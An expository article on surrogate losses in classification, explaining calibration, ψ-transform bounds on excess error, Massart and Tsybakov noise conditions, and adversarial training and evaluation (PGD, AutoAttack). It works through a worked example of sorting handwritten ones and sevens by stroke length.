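# Surrogate losses, classification error and examples near the decision boundary in robust learning

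## Classification error, surrogate losses and small perturbations

A classifier is a rule that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers come from machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the rule's parameters to fit examples with known labels. Training almost never directly minimises how often the rule is wrong (its error rate). It minimises a smoother function, called a surrogate loss, in the hope that the error rate will fall too. Statisticians worked out in the early 2000s when this works. The question became harder after 2013, when researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make accurate neural networks give wrong answers. To withstand such changes, a classifier has to be right on the input it receives and on every input close to it.

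### A two-class example

Suppose a post office has to separate handwritten ones from sevens using one measurement x, the length of the digit's top stroke. The label y is +1 for a seven and −1 for a one. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only four lengths occur.

| Top stroke x | Share of all digits | η(x), the probability of a seven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 40% | 0 |
| 4 mm | 10% | 0.6 |
| 7 mm | 20% | 1 |
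| 10 mm | 30% | 1 |

The last column is the label probability, η(x). Three of the stroke lengths determine the label, but a 4 mm stroke could belong to a one or a seven, because some people draw a long flag on their ones and others draw a short stroke on their sevens.

A score function f gives each input a real number. The sign of that number determines the prediction, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero. For example, if x is the length of a stroke in millimetres, f(x) = x − 6.5 predicts "seven" for strokes longer than 6.5 mm and "one" for shorter strokes, so its boundary is the single point 6.5 mm.

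The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and its average over all digits is the classification error. This classifier is wrong only on the sevens with a 4 mm stroke, which make up 10% × 0.6 = 6% of all digits. The Bayes classifier predicts the more likely label at every input, given by the sign of 2η(x) − 1. It predicts "seven" at 4 mm and is wrong on the ones of that length, which make up 4% of all digits, the lowest error possible using only the stroke length.

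Excess error is a classifier's error minus that floor, here 6% − 4% = 2 percentage points. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) expresses it in general as the sum of |2η(x) − 1| over the inputs where a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Here the two disagree only at 4 mm, which contributes 10% × |1.2 − 1| = 2 percentage points. A disagreement at an input with η = 0.6 therefore adds one fifth as much excess error as a disagreement at an equally common input whose label is certain.

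### Why training uses a surrogate

If the threshold t in f(x) = x − t can vary, moving it from 6.5 to 6.4 changes no prediction and leaves the error at 6%. The error is the same for every threshold between 4 and 7 and drops to 4% only when t passes below 4. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss, but no such direction exists on this flat stretch. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) states that the derivative of the 0-1 loss is zero wherever it exists, so a gradient step does nothing (University of Toronto machine-learning course, 2019).

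When each example has a single measurement, such as length, one can find the best threshold by trying them all, but with many measurements that search becomes infeasible. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) studied classifiers that take the sign of a weighted sum of yes-or-no features. Suppose that some simple rule, of the form "this feature and that feature and not the other", fits 99% of a set of examples. They proved that finding a weighted sum that gets even 51% of the examples right is still NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in reasonable time on every such set unless P = NP. The same holds if 99% is replaced by any fixed percentage below 100, and 51% by any above 50. Giving every example the more common label already gets at least half of them right, so the 51% figure could hardly be lower. The earliest proofs of this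 kind showed only that it is hard to get very close to the best possible agreement, for instance within a factor of 84/85. Later proofs established the 51% result for examples that some weighted sum fits almost perfectly, and the 2010 paper showed that the problem is just as hard when a much simpler rule fits them. These are worst-case results, and Feldman and colleagues note that efficient algorithms do exist when the errors in the labels are random.

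The usual way out is to replace the 0-1 loss with a function that has a useful slope. The common choices depend on the margin m = y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side:

- the hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), used in support vector machines;
- the logistic loss, log₂(1 + e^(−m)), used in logistic regression;
- the exponential loss, e^(−m), used in the boosting algorithm AdaBoost.

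With the threshold at 6.5 mm, three of the sevens receive these losses:

| Digit | Margin | 0-1 | Hinge | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, 10 mm | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Seven, 7 mm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Seven, 4 mm | −2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.72 | 12.18 |

All three losses lie on or above the 0-1 loss at every margin. They are also convex, meaning that they never curve downwards. Rebeschini (2022), in *Convex Loss Surrogates. Elements of Convex Theory*, explains that convexity helps because a line touching the function at one point, with the function's slope there, never rises above the function. The slope at a single point therefore gives information about where the minimum is. He adds that convexity alone does not make a problem easy. A neural network's average loss is not convex in the parameters, but it still has a slope that training can follow.

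In the example, the average hinge loss, or surrogate risk, falls from 0.31 at t = 6.5 to 0.284 at t = 6.4. This slope lets gradient descent lower the threshold to t = 3, where the surrogate risk is lowest for classifiers of this form and the classification error is 4%, the Bayes value.

Minimising the surrogate worked here because the hinge loss is calibrated and the family of thresholds was rich enough. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, at every input where η differs from 1/2, any score of the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. For such losses, a function called the ψ-transform converts excess surrogate risk into a bound on excess error.

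"Calibrated" has a second, more common meaning in machine learning, unrelated to the first. In that sense, a model is calibrated if its stated confidences match how often it is right, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. The hinge loss is calibrated in the sense of Bartlett and colleagues, which requires only that the best possible score have the right sign. But that score is +1 at every input with η above 1/2, whether η is 0.6 or 0.99, so one cannot recover the probability from the score.

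### Robust error

Suppose someone who wants the sorting machine to fail can lengthen or shorten any top stroke by up to 0.8 mm. This limit is the perturbation radius ε, and the inputs within ε of x form the perturbation ball around x. The most popular norm for measuring distance between images is ℓ∞, under which ε limits the change to each pixel separately. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, lets each pixel value change by up to 8/255 of its full range.

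*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) defines two error rates. Natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that a classifier misclassifies, and robust error is the share for which it misclassifies at least one point in the perturbation ball. An input that is misclassified without modification counts toward both, so robust error is always at least as large as natural error.

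With the threshold at 6.5 mm, the natural error is 6%. The sevens with a 7 mm stroke are all classified correctly as written, but an attacker can shorten the stroke to 6.2 mm, and the classifier then labels them as ones. These sevens make up 20% of the digits, so the robust error is 26%. The 20-point difference is the boundary error. With the threshold at 3 mm, both the natural and robust errors are 4%. The two classifiers therefore differ by 2 points in natural error and 22 points in robust error.

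Zhang and colleagues point out that minimising the robust 0-1 loss is NP-hard in general, even when ε is zero, so robust training, like standard training, needs a surrogate loss.

### Adversarial training and its tests

Adversarial training fits the classifier to the worst perturbation of each example instead of to the example itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations:

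min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the perturbation and L for a surrogate loss. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. In the stroke example, with the hinge loss and ε = 0.8, the outer minimum is at t = 2.8 mm. Ordinary training put the threshold at 3 mm, so it has moved 0.2 mm further from the digits at 4 mm.

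Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the perturbation ball and repeatedly takes a step of fixed size in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the ball, PGD moves the point back to the nearest point inside. For example, with the hinge loss and a threshold of 6.5 mm, PGD might attack a seven with a 7 mm stroke by starting at 7.3 mm and taking steps of 0.3 mm. The stroke goes to 7.0, 6.7, 6.4 and then 6.1 mm, which is outside the ball, so PGD moves it back to 6.2 mm. The score there is −0.3, so the attack has succeeded.

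Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10.

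PGD can still fail badly when it has no slope to follow. If the random start in the stroke example had been 7.6 mm, the margin would have been 1.1, where the hinge loss is flat at zero. PGD would have stayed where it was, and a tester might have concluded that the digit was safe. This is called gradient masking, where a model looks robust because gradient-based attacks fail on it, even though other attacks succeed.

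Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same thing in published networks. They blamed PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to many classes. The cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes when a network is very confident, and multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant makes it very confident without changing its predictions.

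AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a success if any of them works. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. On one CIFAR-10 model, the cross-entropy attack alone left accuracy at 79.67%, while the full set reduced it to 40.22%. For 48 of 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

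Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence, and it has become the standard one. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists the accuracy of more than 120 defence models under AutoAttack. A failed attack does not prove that no successful one exists, so robust error measured this way is a lower bound on the true robust error.

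### Two senses of "near the boundary"

When researchers say that hard examples lie "near the decision boundary", they mean one of two things. The classifier with its threshold at 6.5 mm has one example of each kind.

A digit with a 4 mm stroke is a label-uncertain example. Its η is 0.6, so even someone who knew all the probabilities would often guess its label wrong. But it lies 2.5 mm from this classifier's boundary, so no change of 0.8 mm will alter the prediction. A digit with a 7 mm stroke has a certain label but lies only 0.5 mm from the boundary, so a change of that size can carry it across. It is a boundary example, meaning an input that the classifier gets right and that lies within the perturbation radius of the classifier's boundary.

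*Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the best-known boundary example in computer vision, a photograph of a panda. One gradient step changes the image too little for a person to see, but makes a network label it a gibbon.

The difficulty of ordinary learning with a surrogate loss depends on how uncertain the labels are. Bartlett and colleagues observe that the best label is hardest to predict where η is close to 1/2, because the labels there are noisiest, and their bounds improve when such inputs are rare. Robustness depends instead on how far inputs lie from the learned boundary. Zhang and colleagues attribute a model's vulnerability to the large share of the data that lies close to its boundary.

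If η changes smoothly, inputs right beside the Bayes classifier's boundary have uncertain labels, because the classifier switches its answer exactly where η passes through 1/2. This makes it easy to confuse closeness to a decision boundary with uncertainty about the label. But a trained network's boundary can lie elsewhere, including close to a photograph that no person would find ambiguous.

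## How surrogate risk controls classification error

A trained classifier's surrogate risk usually differs from its classification error. With the threshold at 3 mm, the digit-sorting machine has an average hinge loss of 0.08 and an error of 0.04. The size of this gap means little, because it depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the hinge loss by 10 would raise the surrogate risk to 0.8 without changing the best threshold or any prediction.

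Bartlett and colleagues prove that every calibrated loss, multiplied by a suitable constant, lies on or above the 0-1 loss. The error is therefore at most the scaled surrogate risk, but this bound is loose wherever labels are uncertain. If every digit had η = 1/2, every classifier would have an error of 0.5 and an average hinge loss of at least 1.

A more useful comparison is between the excess error and the excess surrogate risk, which is also measured from the lowest value any classifier can reach. At 3 mm both are zero, because the average hinge loss there is 0.08, the lowest any classifier can reach on these digits. At 6.5 mm the excess surrogate risk is 0.31 − 0.08 = 0.23 and the excess error is 0.02. The excess surrogate risk bounds the excess error, and the argument for this starts with a single input.

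### A wrong prediction at a single input

Suppose an input has label probability η and the classifier gives it the score α. If φ is the surrogate loss as a function of the margin, the expected loss at this input, called the conditional risk, is

C_η(α) = η·φ(α) + (1 − η)·φ(−α)

The margin is α when the label is positive and −α when it is negative. Two minima of this function matter:

- H(η) is its lowest value over all scores.
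- H⁻(η) is its lowest value over scores whose sign disagrees with the Bayes classifier. A score of zero counts as disagreeing.

At 4 mm, where η = 0.6, the conditional hinge risk for scores between −1 and 1 is 0.6(1 − α) + 0.4(1 + α) = 1 − 0.2α. It is lowest at α = 1, so H = 0.8. Among scores without the right sign, zero has the lowest risk, so H⁻ = 1. Predicting "one" at this length therefore gives a conditional hinge risk at least 0.2 higher than that of the best score.

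A loss is calibrated when H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than 1/2. If the two were equal at some η, a classifier could come arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate risk there and still make the wrong prediction.

Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative. To see why this condition is sufficient, suppose η is above 1/2. The slope of C_η at α = 0 is (2η − 1)·φ′(0), which is negative when φ′(0) is negative, so C_η is lower at a small positive score than at zero. Because C_η is convex, it is at least as high at every negative score as at zero. So H⁻(η) = φ(0), and H(η) is lower. The hinge loss meets the condition because its corner is at a margin of 1, not 0.

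When a loss has a corner at zero, surrogate risk can approach its minimum without classification error doing the same. One loss that fails the test equals e^(−2m) for negative margins m and e^(−m) for positive ones. It is convex and always decreasing, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. At 4 mm, raising the score slightly above zero lowers the risk from sevens by 0.6 per unit of score and raises the risk from ones by 0.8. Lowering the score below zero lowers the risk from ones by 0.4 and raises the risk from sevens by 1.2. The best score is therefore zero, and a score of −0.001 is almost as good. Training could bring the surrogate risk arbitrarily close to its minimum while the machine kept labelling every 4 mm digit a one.

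Frank adds a test that also covers non-convex losses, provided they are continuous, never increase with the margin and approach zero as it grows. Such a loss is consistent, meaning minimising it always minimises the error, if and only if H(η) is below φ(0) for every η other than 1/2. A score of zero gives a loss of φ(0) whatever the label, so the condition means that for each such η some other score has a lower expected loss. The sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(m), is not convex but passes, because its H(η) is twice the smaller of η and 1 − η, which is below φ(0) = 1 unless η is 1/2.

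### From one input to the average

A wrong prediction at an input adds |2η − 1| to the excess error there, and it adds at least H⁻(η) − H(η) to the excess surrogate risk. The ψ-transform connects these two amounts. Write θ for |2η − 1|, so that the more likely label has probability (1 + θ)/2, and compute H⁻ − H at that probability. The ψ-transform, ψ(θ), is the largest convex function that never exceeds this gap. For a convex calibrated loss the gap is already convex, which gives

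ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2)

The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is that, for any non-negative loss, any classifier and any distribution of data,

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk

The proof has three steps. The numerical example below illustrates each step for the exponential loss with the threshold at 6.5 mm. It uses ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), which is derived in the next part.

1. The excess error is an average over all inputs, counting θ where the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier and 0 elsewhere. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Since ψ(0) = 0, only the inputs with a disagreement contribute to that second average. In the example these are the 4 mm digits, 10% of the total, with θ = 0.2. So ψ(0.02), about 0.0002, is at most 10% × ψ(0.2), about 0.002.
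2. At each of these inputs, ψ(θ) is at most H⁻(η) − H(η). The classifier's score there has the wrong sign, so its conditional risk is at least H⁻(η). The input's own excess surrogate risk is therefore at least ψ(θ). At 4 mm the score is −2.5, with a conditional risk of 7.34 against a minimum of 0.98, which contributes 0.64 after weighting by 10%.
3. The remaining inputs can only add to the excess surrogate risk, because no score has a conditional risk below H(η). Here they bring the total to 0.77.

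The final inequality, 0.0002 ≤ 0.77, is very loose, mainly because the exponential loss is very large for the 4 mm digits, which are far on the wrong side of the boundary. But no tighter bound that depends only on the excess error holds for every distribution. Bartlett and colleagues show that for any θ between 0 and 1 there are a distribution and a classifier whose excess error is exactly θ and whose excess surrogate risk is as close to ψ(θ) as one likes.

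They also prove that a loss is calibrated if and only if, on every distribution, the error approaches the Bayes error as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. This guarantee is for natural error. Frank notes that no convex loss has the corresponding guarantee for robust error on every distribution.

The bound also does not guarantee that a small excess error means a small excess surrogate risk. With the threshold at 3 mm, the signs of the scores are all correct, so the excess error is zero. The excess exponential risk is still 0.09, because the scores are not the ones that minimise the exponential loss.

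### What an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 allows

For the hinge loss, the conditional risk is linear in the score between −1 and 1. Beyond either end, it rises as the score moves further away, unless the label is certain. The minimum risk, H, is reached at +1 or −1, whichever has the sign of the more likely label, and is twice the probability of the less likely label. If that probability is (1 − θ)/2, then H = 1 − θ. Since φ(0) = 1, ψ(θ) = 1 − (1 − θ) = θ.

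For the exponential loss, the conditional risk is η·e^(−α) + (1 − η)·e^α. Setting its derivative to zero gives e^(2α) = η/(1 − η), so the best score is half the logarithm of the odds. Both terms then equal √(η(1 − η)), so H(η) = 2√(η(1 − η)). Substituting η = (1 + θ)/2 turns this into √(1 − θ²), so ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

Zhang and colleagues list the transform for the base-2 logistic loss as well:

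ψ(θ) = ½(1 − θ)·log₂(1 − θ) + ½(1 + θ)·log₂(1 + θ)

Solving ψ(θ) = 0.01 gives the largest excess error possible when the excess surrogate risk is 0.01. The last column of the table gives the same quantity for an excess surrogate risk of 0.0001.

| Loss | φ(m) | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error at 0.01 | At 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − m, 0) | θ | 1 point | 0.01 points |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(m) | θ | 1 point | 0.01 points |
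| Truncated quadratic | max(1 − m, 0)² | θ² | 10 points | 1 point |
| Logistic, base 2 | log₂(1 + e^(−m)) | formula above | 11.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 14.1 points | 1.4 points |

The constants in the table depend on how each loss is scaled. All five losses equal 1 at zero margin, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. With natural logarithms, the logistic loss would be about 0.69 times as large everywhere, and an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 would allow 14 percentage points of excess classification error instead of 12.

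A classifier can have close to the lowest possible exponential loss and still make many more errors than the Bayes classifier. Suppose η is 0.57 for every one of a batch of smudged digits, and the classifier gives each one a score just below zero. It labels them all as ones and is wrong on 57%, while the Bayes classifier is wrong on 43%, so the excess error is 14 percentage points. The average exponential loss is almost exactly 1, and its minimum is 2√(0.57 × 0.43), or 0.99, so someone watching only this loss would conclude that training was nearly finished. The average hinge loss would also be about 1, but its minimum is 0.86, so the excess hinge loss would be 0.14, the same as the excess error.

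### Linear and square-root rates

The bounds for these losses differ because of the shape of ψ near zero. For the hinge loss, ψ is a straight line, so halving the excess surrogate risk halves the largest possible excess error. For the exponential loss, ψ is close to θ²/2 near zero, so the largest possible excess error shrinks only with the square root of the excess surrogate risk. Halving that error therefore requires cutting the excess surrogate risk to about a quarter. To guarantee an excess error of at most 1 percentage point, the excess surrogate risk must be no more than 0.01 for the hinge loss but about 0.00005 for the exponential loss.

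The flatness comes from the curvature of the loss at zero margin. When η is slightly above 1/2, the slope of the conditional risk at zero is θ·φ′(0), which is small. If the loss is curved there, moving to a positive score lowers the conditional risk only briefly before the curvature turns it upwards. The best score is then close to zero, at a distance proportional to θ, and the saving is about half the slope times that distance:

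ψ(θ) ≈ θ² · φ′(0)² / (2φ″(0))

One factor of θ comes from the slope and the other from the distance. For the hinge loss, φ″(0) = 0 and the conditional risk falls linearly until the score reaches 1, however small θ is. The distance is therefore fixed, and the saving is proportional to θ. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which a less curved loss gives a better bound.

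Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, extended this contrast to any task with finitely many labels and possible predictions, including ranking. Every convex loss that is consistent for the task and made of finitely many flat pieces has a linear rate. A loss whose gradient has no sudden jumps, and which is curved where the best prediction changes, can have no rate better than a square root. Their proof uses the same reasoning as the calculation above. They keep the score at the point where the best prediction changes and let the label probabilities approach the tie. The excess error shrinks in proportion to the distance from the tie, while the excess surrogate risk shrinks with the square of that distance. These worst cases depend on label probabilities that are close to a tie.

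### Why the hinge loss is not always the better choice

The ψ-transform theorem does not show how small training can make the excess surrogate risk. In *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014) argue that the theorem alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing a loss, especially when computing time is limited.

Smooth losses, whose slopes change gradually, are easier to optimise. Gradient methods can bring a smooth convex objective within about 1/T² of its minimum after T steps, a faster rate than they can guarantee for a loss with corners. Smoothness can also reduce the number of examples needed. According to Frongillo and Waggoner, the excess surrogate risk after training on n examples typically falls like 1/n for smooth losses, but is likely to fall only like 1/√n for losses made of flat pieces.

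These rates can cancel the hinge loss's advantage. Suppose n is 10,000 and the constants in both rates are 1. The excess surrogate risk is then 0.01 for the hinge loss, which guarantees an excess error of at most 1 percentage point, and 0.0001 for the logistic loss, which guarantees at most 1.2 points. Both guarantees shrink like 1/√n as n grows. Frongillo and Waggoner point out that an earlier argument for the hinge loss over smooth losses relied on the assumption that every surrogate risk falls at the same rate.

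Mahdavi and colleagues studied a smoothed hinge loss, (1/γ)·log(1 + e^(γ(1 − m))), which approaches the ordinary hinge loss as γ grows. For an excess surrogate risk of 0.01, the ψ-transform bounds the excess error at 8.6 percentage points when γ = 1 and 1.8 when γ = 10, compared with 1 for the hinge loss. More smoothing therefore loosens this bound but makes the surrogate risk easier to minimise. The best γ balances the two effects, and under favourable conditions Mahdavi and colleagues obtain an excess error that falls faster than 1/√n.

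For years, results like these suggested that no convex loss could be smooth and also have a linear rate. Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, showed that one can. Their general construction builds the error measure into the loss. In one version with two classes, it amounts to cutting the natural-log logistic loss at zero margin and inserting a straight segment with the same slope, running from a margin of −1 to a margin of 1:

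- for m ≥ 1, the loss is log(1 + e^(1 − m));
- for m between −1 and 1, it is log 2 + (1 − m)/2;
- for m ≤ −1, it is 1 + log(1 + e^(−1 − m)).

The pieces meet without a corner, so the loss is smooth, but it has no curvature at zero, so the square-root limit of Frongillo and Waggoner does not apply. Its ψ(θ) is at least θ/2, and an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 limits the excess classification error to just under 2 percentage points. Unlike the hinge loss, it also allows the label probability η to be recovered from the score that minimizes the surrogate risk, which is 1 plus the log odds when η is above 1/2.

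The guarantee weakens as the number of classes grows. For ordinary classification, the bound from Cao and colleagues multiplies the excess surrogate risk by the number of classes, so with 1,000 classes an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees nothing about classification error. Computing the gradient also requires sorting each example's class scores, although the predicted class is still the one with the largest score.

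These bounds all measure excess risk relative to the best of all possible functions. Real models come from restricted families, within which minimising even a calibrated loss can give the wrong classifier. Suppose 1% of the digits with a 10 mm stroke were ones. The Bayes classifier would not change, and neither would the 3 mm threshold that minimises the hinge loss among scores of the form x − t. But the threshold that minimises the exponential loss would move from 3.9 mm to 5.4 mm, because at 3.9 mm each 10 mm one would have a loss of more than 400. The machine would then label every 4 mm digit a one, adding 2 percentage points to the error.

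More data would not help, because the classifier that minimizes surrogate risk within this family is not the Bayes classifier. The theorem still holds, since an excess surrogate risk of about 0.44 allows for far more than 2 points of excess error. Minimizing surrogate risk over a family that allows a separate score for each length would recover the Bayes classifier.

In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) develops bounds that account for the model family. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is the special case in which the family contains every function. The choice of family can reverse the ranking of losses. Zhong cites experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses that were consistent only for the family in use performed significantly better than a loss consistent for unrestricted functions.

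## Why examples with uncertain labels widen the gap

For the exponential loss, an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 allows up to 14.1 percentage points of excess error. The smudged digits, which all have η = 0.57, come close to this limit. On clearer digits, the same excess surrogate risk would allow far fewer errors.

### What a wrong prediction costs

A score just on the wrong side of zero has a conditional exponential risk about 1 − 2√(η(1 − η)) above the minimum. At η = 0.57 this difference is 0.0098, so if every example has this η, a classifier can put every score on the wrong side of zero with an excess surrogate risk of only 0.01.

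At η = 0.95 the difference is 0.56, so at most 0.01/0.56 = 1.8% of the predictions can be wrong. Each wrong prediction contributes |2η − 1| = 0.9, so the excess error is at most 1.6 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for other batches in which every input has the same η.

| η at every input | Lowest cost of a wrong prediction | Largest share wrong | Largest excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
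| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 100% | 2 points |
| 0.57 | 0.0098 | 100% | 14 points |
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 49% | 9.9 points |
| 0.75 | 0.134 | 7.5% | 3.7 points |
| 0.95 | 0.564 | 1.8% | 1.6 points |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1% | 1 point |

The excess error can be largest at the value of η where the excess surrogate risk is just enough for every prediction to be wrong. Closer to 1/2, every prediction can still be wrong, but each one adds less to the excess error. As training reduces the surrogate risk, this worst value of η moves towards 1/2, so the worst case depends more on inputs whose labels are nearly random. For an excess surrogate risk of 0.0001, the worst value of η is 0.507.

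Uncertain labels widen the gap for losses that are curved at zero margin, such as the exponential, logistic and truncated quadratic losses, but not for the hinge loss. With the hinge loss, a wrong prediction adds at least |2η − 1| to the excess hinge risk and exactly |2η − 1| to the excess error. An excess hinge risk of 0.01 therefore allows up to 7.1% of predictions to be wrong at η = 0.57 and only 1.1% at η = 0.95, but the excess error is at most 1 percentage point in both cases.

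### When no label is close to a coin toss

Most data sets mix certain and uncertain labels. In the original digit example, only the 4 mm strokes are uncertain, and they make up 10% of the digits. Misclassifying all of them adds at least 10% × 0.020 = 0.002 to the exponential risk and 2 points to the error. Misclassifying all the strokes of any other length adds at least 0.2 to the risk, because those labels are certain and each length accounts for at least 20% of the digits. On these digits, an excess exponential risk of 0.01 therefore allows at most 2 points of excess error, rather than 14.

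A general guarantee of this kind needs an assumption about η. Massart's noise condition, named after the statistician Pascal Massart, is that |2η − 1| is at least some constant θ₀ > 0 at almost every input. The digits satisfy it with θ₀ = 0.2, because η is never strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. Under this condition, Zhong proves a linear bound for the truncated quadratic, logistic and exponential losses:

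excess error ≤ (θ₀ / ψ(θ₀)) × excess surrogate risk

The bound follows from the shape of ψ. The ratio ψ(θ)/θ is the smallest possible excess surrogate risk per unit of excess error at an input with |2η − 1| = θ. Because ψ is convex and starts at zero, this ratio never falls as θ grows, so it is lowest at the smallest θ that the condition permits. Zhong states the bound for excess surrogate risks up to ψ(θ₀), above which the ordinary ψ-transform bound is tighter.

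For the exponential loss and θ₀ = 0.2, the multiplier is 9.9. At an excess surrogate risk of 0.01, the excess error is therefore at most 9.9 percentage points, a modest improvement on the bound of 14.1 without the condition. At 0.0001, the bound is 0.1 points with the condition and 1.4 without it. If θ₀ is 0.9, as in the batch with η = 0.95, the multiplier is only 1.6.

Frank gives a version with 1 in place of θ₀ in the numerator. It is looser for the exponential loss, with a multiplier of about 50 when θ₀ = 0.2, but it covers some non-convex losses that need no noise condition. Frank extends it to robust error, where the condition applies to the label probabilities after an optimal attack.

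Massart's condition can also make classification error fall faster than these conversion bounds can show. If η is never between 0.4 and 0.6, any estimate of η that is off by less than 0.1 at every input gives exactly the Bayes classifier. *A Case of Exponential Convergence Rates for SVM* (2022) explains that when the probability of a larger estimation error falls exponentially with the number of examples n, the average excess classification error does too. Identifying the more likely label can therefore take far fewer examples than estimating its exact probability. If the surrogate risk falls like a power of n, the conversion bounds can show at best that the excess classification error falls at the same rate.

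### When few labels are close to a coin toss

Massart's condition fails if η changes continuously and inputs occur right where it crosses 1/2. For example, if stroke lengths vary continuously and sevens gradually become more likely as the stroke gets longer, some digits will have η = 0.5001. Tsybakov's noise condition allows such inputs but limits how common they are. In the form that *When do Support Vector Machines learn fast?* uses, the share of inputs with |2η − 1| ≤ u is at most C·u^q for every u > 0, where C is a constant.

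The exponent q measures how quickly uncertain inputs become rare as η approaches 1/2. If η crosses 1/2 with a constant slope and stroke lengths near the crossing are equally common, halving u halves the share of inputs, so q = 1. If the slope is the same but the density of stroke lengths is proportional to their distance from the crossing, q = 2. If η is nearly flat as it crosses, q is below 1. A value of q = 0 imposes no restriction, and Massart's condition is the limit as q goes to infinity.

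The resulting bound is simplest to derive for the truncated quadratic loss, where ψ(θ) = θ². Let E be the excess error, S the excess surrogate risk and p the share of inputs on which the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier.

1. Over the inputs with a disagreement, |2η − 1| averages E/p. The average of its square is at least (E/p)², so S is at least p × (E/p)² = E²/p. The same excess error costs less when it is spread over more inputs.
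2. A large p with a small E requires many inputs with η near 1/2, and Tsybakov's condition limits their number. It implies that p ≤ c·E^(q/(q+1)) for some constant c.
3. Substituting this limit for p gives E ≤ (c·S)^((q+1)/(q+2)).

The exponent (q + 1)/(q + 2) runs from 1/2, the square-root rate, to 1, the linear rate.

| q | Labels near η = 1/2 | Exponent | Dividing S by 100 divides the bound by |
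|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No assumption | 1/2 | 10 |
| 1 | η crosses 1/2 at a steady slope | 2/3 | 22 |
| 2 | The data also thin out towards the crossing | 3/4 | 32 |
| No upper limit | η stays away from 1/2 | 1 | 100 |

The exponent determines how much further training on the surrogate lowers the bound on excess error. Halving the bound requires cutting S to a quarter of its value when q = 0, to about 35% when q = 1 and to half under Massart's condition. Practitioners cannot calculate the bound from the training loss alone, because η is unknown for real data and they have to assume values for q and c.

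Suppose, for example, that |2η − 1| takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often, so that q = 1 and c = √2. For the truncated quadratic loss, an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 then guarantees an excess error of at most 5.8 percentage points, compared with 10 without this assumption. The actual worst case is 4.8 points, which occurs when the classifier is wrong on the 31% of inputs with the most uncertain labels. At an excess surrogate risk of 0.0001, the guarantee is 0.27 points instead of 1.

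Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) prove the bound with this constant in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*. An earlier bound by Bartlett and colleagues has the same exponent but is 2.5 times as large when q = 1. In the example, it would allow 14.7 points at an excess surrogate risk of 0.01, which is worse than the bound with no assumption. Mao and colleagues also prove what they believe are the first bounds of this kind for more than two classes. In these bounds, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels replaces |2η − 1|.

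Mao and colleagues list the same formula for the exponential and logistic losses. Strictly, it holds only after doubling those losses, because their ψ is close to θ²/2, not θ², near zero. The factor of two changes the constant but not the exponent.

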